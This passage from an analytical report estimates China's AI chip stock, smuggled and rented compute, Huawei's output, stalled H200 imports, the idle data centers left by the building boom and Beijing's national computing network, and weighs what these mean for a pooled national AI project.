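Pooling could also leave China with fewer new ideas. Brookings describes how separate Chinese companies found different ways to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the earlier words. Alibaba worked on quantization, storing a model's numbers with fewer digits, and halved the memory its models need without a loss in performance. Moonshot applied quantization during training and produced a fast reasoning model that works with 4-bit numbers. Brookings adds that copying the outputs of American models may explain part of this progress, but it thinks the innovations are real.

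Such methods can partly replace chips. A new method that halves the compute a model needs helps the developer as much as doubling its chips. Pooling five equal clusters at 80 percent efficiency gives a fourfold gain, which equals two such halvings. If five rival teams would find two more of these methods than a merged team in the same time, the merger gains nothing. No one knows how to estimate how many more the rivals would find. A merged team would also look for such methods, and could test them on larger models.

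Competing laboratories have also been able to learn from each other without a merger, because most leading Chinese developers published their methods and released their models' weights. That is starting to change. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. The draft export rules may encourage others to do the same, although the rules exempt open-source technology that is already public. If the laboratories become more secretive, a shared project would gain more from putting their researchers together.

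However, a national project would not have to end the competition, because it would need only part of the country's compute. The remaining companies could keep trying new designs on smaller models, and the project could adopt whatever worked, which would preserve some of the variety. But those companies could no longer compete to build the largest models, and many of their best researchers might leave for the project or for jobs abroad.

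An early test of the shortage argument may come from DeepSeek. The company has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers. If V5 is clearly better than the models of Chinese rivals with fewer chips, that would count against the view that pooling merely reshuffles compute, since one company would have turned a large supply of domestic chips into a lead. If those rivals keep pace, the case for variety would be stronger. A large rise in Chinese chip production would also weaken the shortage argument, because a project could then grow without taking chips from anyone. But companies would also have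 less need to pool, since each could buy more chips.

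## How many AI chips China has, who holds them and how many it adds

Data centers in China probably held AI chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million H100 equivalents abroad. Analysts base these rough estimates on sales records, smuggling cases, official totals, and guesses about how much people in China use AI. The estimates agree more closely than the quality of the evidence justifies.

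### Adding up sales and production

The most direct method is to work out who bought the chips each chipmaker has sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and others report, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This is easy for models such as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so nearly all of them went to Chinese customers.

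According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million. The figure excludes smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Chips are also recorded as sold before they are in use, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers them to a server assembler, and the finished servers may not be running until months later.

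Errors in such a count can be large compared with China's share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the group removed about 1 million H100e from its world total because it had counted some of the American company Oracle's chips twice. It had assigned about the same amount of compute to all of China.

ChinaTalk tried to include everything, and came to 2.8 million H100e:

| Where the compute came from | ChinaTalk's median, in H100e | 90 percent range |
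|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million H100e, from several million chips of very different quality. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, but together they equal only 224,000 H100e. Each of the 116,000 H800s counts as one H100e. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. Nine other makers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, supplied the remaining 200,000 H100e or so, and each has its own chip designs.

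The total is based on the chips' rated speeds and does not subtract chips that have burned out. ChinaTalk warns that it is unclear how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice.

Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that China accounts for about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022. Smuggling explains most of the gap between this figure and Epoch AI's other figure of just over 5 percent. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e to the roughly 1.1 million that Chinese companies owned through legal channels raises China's share to about 9 percent.

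### The smuggled third

The median of 660,000 smuggled H100e comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the same flow from both ends.

Epoch AI listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have been diverted or gone missing, which total the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

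Epoch AI then guessed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 280,000 by 0.25 gives 1.1 million. After discounts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, the median estimate with this method is 530,000.

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found dozens of these sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 that year, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got about 700,000 H100e over the two years. With inputs this uncertain, the estimates from the two ends could agree by chance. Epoch AI concedes that detection rates of 10 and 80 percent imply very different totals, and that the evidence doesn't show which is closer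 to the truth.

Other published estimates are similar but not independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk projected that figure forward, and Epoch AI's gray-market calculation follows the CNAS method. A single indictment can also change an estimate substantially. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

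Evidence published since then suggests that the smuggling was at least substantial. Epoch AI found in September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The same month, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, described further cases of diversion and judged that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

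Smuggled chips would be more useful to a pooled project than most others in China, because smugglers have little reason to bring in weak hardware. They bring in H100s, H200s and newer B200s, and each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. Smuggled chips and H800s together provide between 570,000 and 780,000 H100e, depending on the smuggling estimate used, and make up most of the high-end Nvidia compute inside China.

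They would also be awkward to collect. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which suggests that many are held in small groups. Nvidia doesn't service them. But selling these chips is not a crime in China, so the owners have more reason to hide them from Washington than from Beijing.

### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk's second estimate is based on how many chips China's AI services would need, rather than on chip sales. It also came to 2.8 million H100e, though its author had not seen the first estimate's total.

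The calculation goes as follows:

1. Chatbots, business software, video feeds, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so these services need about 431,000 H100e installed.
3. Training needs another 128,000 H100e, which brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, so the whole stock is 558,000 / 0.20, or about 2.8 million.

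The estimate depends heavily on the 20 percent assumed in the last step. Assuming 30 percent gives a stock of 1.9 million, and assuming 10 percent gives 5.6 million. ChinaTalk based the 20 percent on conversations and on ranges that others had proposed.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle part of the time, and dividing it by the share of chips in use counts that idle time again. Only the average number of chips running should be divided by 20 percent. That is the 237,000 from the first step plus about 34,000 for training (298 million H100e-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). The result is about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure, so the agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is weak support for either.

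Several of the inputs are guesses too. The author assumes that Chinese businesses use 40 percent as much AI as American ones. He also raises DeepSeek's published training time by half, because he suspects that Chinese labs understate theirs. The 20 percent is also an assumption that went into the calculation, so it is not evidence that four-fifths of China's chips are free for a national project.

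### What official totals imply

Chinese officials report computing capacity in petaflops, where one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Inner Mongolia, a cold region with cheap power and many company-built data centers, reportedly has 297,000 petaflops of "intelligent" (AI) computing. That is about one-seventh of the national total, which would therefore be about 2.1 million petaflops. An H100 peaks at about 1 petaflop on 16-bit numbers, so if the officials count 16-bit operations, China has about 2.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

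This is close to the 2 million or so that Epoch AI's work implies, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The reported totals don't include the numerical precision used. If they are for 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast, the same total equals only about 1 million H100e. Officials may include old chips that Epoch AI leaves out, and local governments may report a center's planned full capacity. Epoch AI's figure is also for the end of 2025, while the 2,180 exaflops (2.18 million petaflops) that Exame reported is for June 2026.

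A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the national total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit computation, it equals 1.6 million H100e, somewhat below Epoch AI's figure for the same date. The speech's figure would also mean that the national total grew by 37 percent in six months. New chips could explain much of that growth, but so could a change in what officials count.

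Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, which is 160,000 petaflops, or about 80,000 petaflops at 16 bits. Horinger would therefore make up 27 percent of the region's total if officials count 16-bit operations, and 54 percent if they count 8-bit ones. The lower share seems more plausible because the region has so many other data centers. This is weak evidence that officials count 16-bit operations, which would mean China has about 2 million H100e.

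### Who holds the chips

Much less is known about who owns this compute. Epoch AI puts all mainland buyers into one category, "China", which covers any company based in the country, whether or not the state owns it. No public estimate appears to divide China's stock among platform companies, telecom operators, local governments and state laboratories, the division that matters most for pooling.

The platform companies are probably the largest private owners of AI chips. They buy Nvidia chips whenever the US and Chinese governments both allow it, and Alibaba and Baidu also design their own. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip unit has sold about 470,000 chips and Baidu's about 200,000, though together these amount to fewer than 100,000 H100e. It is unclear how many went into the companies' own data centers. State telecom operators and local centers have a good deal of nominal capacity,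 some of it idle, but their share of the national total is hard to estimate.

Epoch AI's method assigns chips to their owner, so chips that a start-up rents from Alibaba count as Alibaba's. To take over those chips, Beijing would have to deal with both Alibaba and the start-up, which may be halfway through a training run.

The compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, and makes up more than a third of it. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts what American laboratories rent from what American cloud companies own, and concludes that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Their use would reach the upper figure only if they rented nearly everything left over, so it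 is a ceiling rather than a realistic estimate.

Beijing cannot requisition these chips, many of which belong to American companies. It could press ByteDance to run a national project's jobs on those ByteDance rents, but the November export rule has made that access less secure.

ChinaTalk doubts that chips rented abroad are useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong when the whole run happens in one foreign data center, since little data then has to travel to or from China. Moonshot reportedly depends on overseas compute for its major releases, which is further evidence against ChinaTalk's view.

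### The largest known clusters

Horinger is the largest site in China with a detailed public estimate. From satellite images of the site's cooling equipment, Epoch AI estimated that it had 81,000 H100e of compute in August 2026 and that its computers used 170 megawatts. About half of the compute is in one building, which began operating that month. Another building should bring the campus to about 104,000 H100e around the end of the year. Huawei owns the chips, which are Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs.

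Horinger has only about 4 percent of China's compute and 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, the largest American data center. To train at a single site, a pooled project would have to start with Horinger or build a new data center.

Other claims are harder to check. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster would have about 38,000 H100e. DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia would have twice that, but it still has to be filled with chips.

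The largest cluster that a Chinese company uses may be outside China. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, cited an industry estimate that ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia would perhaps reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. If one B300, a recent Nvidia chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e, that is more than 600,000 H100e, over seven times what Horinger had in August.

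Satellite images can reveal a new campus with its own cooling towers, but they don't show who owns the chips in an ordinary city data center. If China had 2 million H100e or more in mid-2026, well over 90 percent of that compute was outside Horinger. Neither the owner nor the cluster size is public for most of the compute outside Horinger.

### What Huawei can make

Directed supply depends on how many new chips China gets each year, and Huawei supplies most of the domestically made ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will produce.

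The headline number hides how few of these chips China can make without foreign parts. In the table, the units are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column multiplies them by each chip's rated speed. (Rounding makes the sum slightly lower than 880,000.)

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
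| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Half of the units are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill, the stage in which a trained model processes a user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory matters less. The other chips would be better for a training project. Together they provide about 490,000 H100e, of which only about 120,000 comes from chips with Chinese HBM.

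Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei must rely on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. By industry estimates, CXMT will start 30,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But a chip is finished about five months after its wafer is started, and other Chinese chip designers want the memory too.

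Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100e a year by 2028. It could make fewer chips suitable for training in 2027 than in 2026, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone before CXMT has fully replaced it. A single customer could then buy much of the supply. DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 950DTs is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The estimate of smuggled HBM is especially uncertain, and Epoch AI, which made it, calls it highly speculative. Epoch treated unusual rises in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as smuggling, then divided the extra revenue by an assumed price.

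Memory is the main limit for now, but the factories that make the arithmetic part of the chip have a problem of their own. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and one defect can ruin it. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies, called the yield, shrinks exponentially with size:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimeter phone chip has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimeter die would have a yield of only 12 percent.

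The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and the 950 uses two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, about 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so a wafer would produce roughly three times as many good ones. The 70 percent in the example is an assumption, so only the comparison is informative. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to get more good ones from each wafer, even though this made each new chip slower at arithmetic than the old one. TSMC had made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained through a shell company. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature.

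The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. Epoch AI calculates that under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in that year alone. The government's 2030 target for the whole country equals about 10 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Either officials expect Chinese factories to make far fewer chips than Epoch's optimistic estimate, or they set a target they were sure to beat.

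### The H200s that Beijing held back

Imports could have made up for weak domestic production in 2026. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. In January the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications to sell it to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exports of 3 million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

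Grunewald's forecast for 2026 was much lower, but it also relied on the H200. He expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent would be legal H200s and 25 percent Ascends made in China. Smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad would account for the rest. At 2.5 H100e per B300, the total is about 800,000 H100e, including about 480,000 from H200s and 200,000 from Ascends made in China.

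Most of the H200s didn't reach China. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China*. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

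Sales then picked up for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that this figure covers all licensed products of the H200's generation, not only the H200. At $25,000 to $34,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips. On November 17 Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments and that its sales guidance included no more of them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

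Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by then, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The mainland therefore probably has tens of thousands of legal H200s, a small fraction of the 480,000 in the forecast. Washington had approved sales to ten companies, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports.

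The forecast was too low for Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e is more than four times the forecast's 200,000, though Grunewald may have given less weight than Epoch to chips with slow memory. This roughly cancels the forecast's overestimate of H200s, so its total may turn out close to right or even low. China is getting the compute, but in a form less suited to training, with far fewer H200s than expected and many chips built to process prompts.

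The same Reuters report says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because that many chips would cost $15 billion or more, several times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler had also described earlier exports as very few. Perhaps middlemen bought some of the chips in sales that Nvidia didn't record as Chinese, or the number is too high.

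If it is even roughly right, the chips would provide about 600,000 H100e of compute, more than all the HBM-equipped chips that Huawei will make in 2026. They are all the same model and run Nvidia's software. Beijing could allow the imports on condition that the buyers make the chips available to one project, which would not require removing any chips from working data centers. The buyers would object because they bought the chips for their own use, and Washington approved the sales to specific companies under security conditions. Even so, the state could direct these chips more easily than almost any others that Chinese companies have bought.

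Excluding the chips in Hong Kong, China is probably adding about 1.1 million H100e in 2026: 880,000 from Huawei, under 100,000 from H200s, and perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 from other Chinese makers. If smuggling continued at the 2025 pace of about 480,000 H100e a year, the total would be closer to 1.6 million. Adding 1.1 to 1.6 million would increase the stock inside China by 55 to 80 percent in a year, which is well above the roughly 40 percent implied by the official target for 2030 but less than the doubling in *AI 2027*. If Beijing sent 80 percent of Huawei's 2026 output to one project, the project would receive about 700,000 H100e, of which only about 390,000 would come from chips with HBM.

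## The national computing network and the idle data centers

A pooled project could most easily take chips that nobody else was using. China seemed to have many idle chips in 2024 and 2025, after local governments and private investors had built data centers much faster than customers arrived. The state has since connected many of these centers to a national network meant to match spare capacity with users. How much these chips would help a frontier project depends on whether they are still idle and whether they could train a large model.

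### How the boom left capacity unused

In February 2022 Beijing launched East Data West Computing, a program to send data from crowded eastern cities for processing in western regions, where power is cheap and the air is cool. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) describes it as China's fourth national transfer project, after those that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. The program named eight hubs and ten clusters of data centers, and local leaders set up special teams to build them.

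Local officials had incentives to build data centers regardless of demand. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments raced to meet their digitalization targets, often without regard for demand or the local power grid. Subsidies also attracted private money, some of it from property investors who needed somewhere to put their capital after the real estate slump. Some officials exploited the system to collect the subsidies. A project manager told Reuters (2025) that builders expected the government and state-owned firms to become their customers.

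Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in these centers rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion) in 2024. According to TechSpot, developers announced more than 500 public and private data centers in those two years and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024.

Demand then shifted from training models toward running them. Early in the boom, many Chinese companies were training their own language models, but DeepSeek's strong, freely available model gave them less reason to continue. Running finished models favors chips with fast memory in places close to users, while many of the new centers had older chips and were far away. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that some centers became outdated before they were fully operational, and that the market for renting AI chips collapsed.

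The cost of sending data over long distances also offset much of what western centers saved on electricity. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that a 1-gigabit-per-second private line cost about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month, and that this made up 75 percent of the total cost of some computing tasks. The routes were often indirect. Data from Qingyang, one of the western clusters, went further west to Lanzhou before heading east. Some tasks couldn't run in the west at all, because the software was incompatible or because they were written for AI chips and the center had only ordinary processors.

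Poor software is still a problem. In September 2026, Shi Tianhui, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Qingcheng Jizhi, told reporters that many buyers of domestic AI hardware struggle to run it efficiently (United Daily News, 2026). Open-source programs run on Nvidia chips within days, while the tools for Chinese chips are less complete.

### What the occupancy figures measured

The usual evidence for idle chips is a low "utilization rate", but reports use that phrase for several things. One is occupancy, the share of time that a data center's chips are in use at all. Engineers use it to mean how much of the chips' peak speed is used, so a fully occupied center still has low utilization in this sense if its jobs run at a fifth of peak speed.

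| Figure | When | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 percent unused | March 2025 | Chinese news outlets | Newly built computing resources |
| 34 to 41 percent in use | May 2025 | A Beijing industry association | Racks in three western clusters |
| 20 to 30 percent in use | July 2025 | Four unnamed sources | Centers from the local building boom |
| Over 85 percent in use | January 2026 | Beijing's city government | Computing capacity in the city's program |
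| Rarely above 20 percent in use | June 2026 | The head of a cloud company | Chips that a typical customer has reserved |

The 80 percent figure comes from an *MIT Technology Review* investigation cited in AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). It describes "up to" 80 percent of new capacity, so it doesn't mean that four-fifths of all China's chips were idle. The Reuters sources gave an estimate, and apparently none of these numbers comes from a published national measurement.

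The rack figure is the easiest to misread because a rack is only the cabinet that holds servers, and many racks in a half-empty data center contain none. If 60 percent of the racks in Gui'an are unused, the data centers there have spare floor space and perhaps spare power, but not necessarily spare chips. Many western centers were renting out racks or storing data, which led some analysts to rename the program "East Data West Storage".

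The glut led local governments to abandon projects. Reuters counted 11 cancellations in 2023 and over 100 in the eighteen months before July 2025. In early 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, began a nationwide review. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. One of Reuters' sources said developers would also need a contract with a customer and would have to meet a minimum rate of use.

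Some local governments also changed their incentives. Zhongwei, a cluster in the western region of Ningxia, now rewards builders only once they have found clients and installed equipment. But subsidies continue. According to Lian (2026), Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has set aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for compute. Ginger River Review reports that Xi Jinping still warned against disorderly expansion when he visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia in October 2026.

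### Whether the chips are still idle

The most direct evidence that the glut has ended comes from the Beijing city government. In January 2026 a city official said that subsidies worth over 700 million yuan since 2023 had raised overall use to over 85 percent and cut computing costs for nearly 100 companies by more than 15 percent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets computing capacity of 200,000 PFLOPs by 2027* (2026). The official was describing the success of the city's own program and didn't explain how the city measured use. Beijing is also home to many of China's AI developers, so its data centers should be among the easiest in the country to fill. High use there doesn't show that centers in provinces such as Gansu are full.

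China's average daily token use passed 140 trillion by the end of March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level of early 2024, according to official figures in Global Times. The number of chips needed to meet this demand is less certain. Running a model takes about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses, a third of what training takes. If the average token uses 20 billion parameters and the chips achieve 20 percent of their peak speed, 140 trillion tokens a day would need about 320 exaflops of installed capacity, or 17 percent of the 1,882 exaflops that officials reported for the same date. At 50 billion parameters and 10 percent of peak speed, they would need about 1,600 exaflops, or 86 percent.

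Those inputs are guesses, and the result shows that the token count is a poor guide to occupancy, but it explains the original glut quite well. Even with the higher inputs, token use in early 2024 would have needed less than 2 exaflops, so developers were building for demand that, apart from training, barely existed yet.

The growth of the total stock gives a better limit. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), official AI capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, which implies about 790 exaflops in June 2025. Suppose three-quarters of all that capacity had been idle in 2025, which is far more than the reports claimed, and that none of it had found work since. It would still make up only 27 percent of the 2026 total. (Some of the growth may reflect changes in what officials count.)

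In June, Fang Lei, the chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that high-performance compute was in short supply even though most customers other than model developers rarely used more than 20 percent of the chips they had reserved. Fang has an interest in saying so, because his company charges by the amount of computing done instead of by the hour, but the waste he describes is plausible because companies have to reserve enough chips for their busiest moments.

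In October 2026 Liu Yunjie, the network scientist who proposes a "high-speed rail" for compute, still listed the need to increase the use of computing capacity in western China among the country's practical difficulties. Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reports that Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, expects a shortage of domestic AI servers through 2030. In the same interview, he warned against duplicate projects and idle resources.

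The general surplus of 2025 has therefore probably gone, at least for good chips in large clusters. The remaining idle compute is likely to be remote, hard to program, or reserved by customers who use it only occasionally.

### Idle chips that could train a large model

Pretraining needs thousands of similar chips on one fast local network, all free for the same weeks. Spare capacity rarely meets these conditions. If 100 centers had 1,000 chips each and 30 percent of the chips at each were busy, 70,000 chips would be idle, enough in total for a serious training run. But no center could offer more than 700 chips without evicting customers, or more than 1,000 even if it did.

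The customers in Fang's example leave their chips idle 80 percent of the time, but the gaps may last only minutes and come at different times on different machines. Scheduling software can fill them with small jobs, but a training run can't use them well because the whole run would have to wait whenever one customer took its chips back.

Much of the rest could never train a model, because it consists of empty racks with no chips or ordinary processors that are far too slow. By 2025 the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers, but Hanso's figures for 2023 show only 60 intelligent (AI) computing centers, alongside 633 large data centers of other kinds. The dates differ and the number of AI centers has grown since, but much of what people called idle "computing power" probably had little to do with AI chips.

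Small groups of older accelerators are more useful. They could run the side jobs in a split workload, so long as the model or a smaller version of it fits on the chips at each site. The project would still need engineers to adapt its software to each type of chip, which may not be worth their time for a center with 200 old cards.

The procurement figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute is idle. Reuters found about 39.5 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) of state investment from 2023 to mid-2025. DeepSeek's reported order for Huawei chips works out at $32,000 per H100e. If all the money had gone on chips at that price, the state-funded centers would have about 170,000 H100e. If three-quarters of those were idle, that would be about 130,000, or 6 to 7 percent of China's roughly 2 million H100e. The figure for these centers is probably lower, because the money also paid for buildings,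 cooling and power equipment. The national total could be higher, because the documents do not cover everything that private investors and telecom operators built. But there is no sign of a hidden reserve comparable to the compute of a leading American laboratory.

Empty data center space may be more useful to a national project than the idle chips. Through directed supply, the state could install new Huawei systems in a half-filled center with a working power connection sooner than at an undeveloped site, provided the center's cooling can handle them.

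### The network that Beijing has built

The state's main response to the glut is the national integrated computing network. East Data West Computing already included plans for a unified network before the glut. In April 2026 the Politburo listed computing among six kinds of infrastructure to expand, along with water, electricity, communications, urban pipelines and logistics.

The physical network is well advanced. According to China.com.cn (2026), an NDRC spokesperson said in June that China had laid 145 main fiber cables around the eight hubs by the end of 2025, and that data now takes less than 20 milliseconds to travel between hubs, or from any province to a hub. In 2025, a project manager told Reuters that many remote centers still missed the 20-millisecond target. Both accounts may be right, because a fast connection between two hubs doesn't guarantee a fast connection to every data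 center around them.

A system of exchanges runs on top of these cables. By September 2026 the government had approved 17 regional nodes, and an official construction plan for the interconnection nodes describes how they work:

1. A data center registers its capacity with a node and receives a standard identifying code.
2. The node connects to the center's management software and passes information about its resources on to a national node.
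3. A customer states what a job needs, and the node searches for suitable offers and recommends one.
4. The node's service center handles the trade, sends the task to the chosen data center and delivers the data.

By September, the marketplace on the national platform had attracted more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, and it offered more than 2,000 computing products, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Cao Zhiguang is a vice-president of one operator, a subsidiary of Sugon, the computer maker that built the machine at the network's main node in Zhengzhou. He said in *织就算力一张网* (2026), a feature in a Guiyang newspaper, that scheduling work across centers and moving jobs away from busy hours had raised use across the network from under 50 percent to full load. An average of exactly full load would be remarkable for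 any shared system, so the figure may describe peak periods or only some of the centers.

China has made faster progress in monitoring its computing power than in scheduling work across it. The industry ministry announced in September that it could monitor computing power nationwide, and platforms in all 31 provincial regions now feed into the national one, according to a Xinhua report from the same conference. Before that, officials had no clear count of how much capacity existed. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, gave a more modest account in July, saying that about 70 percent of the country's computing resources were in a database that updates in real time, according to China Daily. He expects the network to begin coordinating tasks among selected participants over the next five years, at first within companies or between cooperating firms. Moving tasks freely among providers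 could take another decade or two.

The NDRC spokesperson likewise said that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs. For an earlier research program, MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) offered support to teams that could build a system to manage different kinds of chips at five or more computing centers by 2026. The teams had to show that the system could place jobs such as data processing and machine learning. The notice set a separate goal of keeping 10,000 chips training stably for at least 30 days. A national dispatcher for thousands of centers is far more ambitious than the five-center system, but it wouldn't achieve the stable training goal.

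### The 2 trillion yuan draft

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a larger plan to spend $295 billion, about 2 trillion yuan, on data centers over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The country's scattered centers would form one network by 2028. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. Bloomberg's sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

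Beijing has since adopted the network as policy several times, but it has apparently not publicly adopted this draft. On July 31 an NDRC spokesperson said the country's computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of direct investment from 2026 to 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). According to an investor feed on Webull, the NDRC said at the same press conference that it was still writing detailed plans for each of the six networks. The industry ministry's five-year plan followed in September and included 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure of all kinds.

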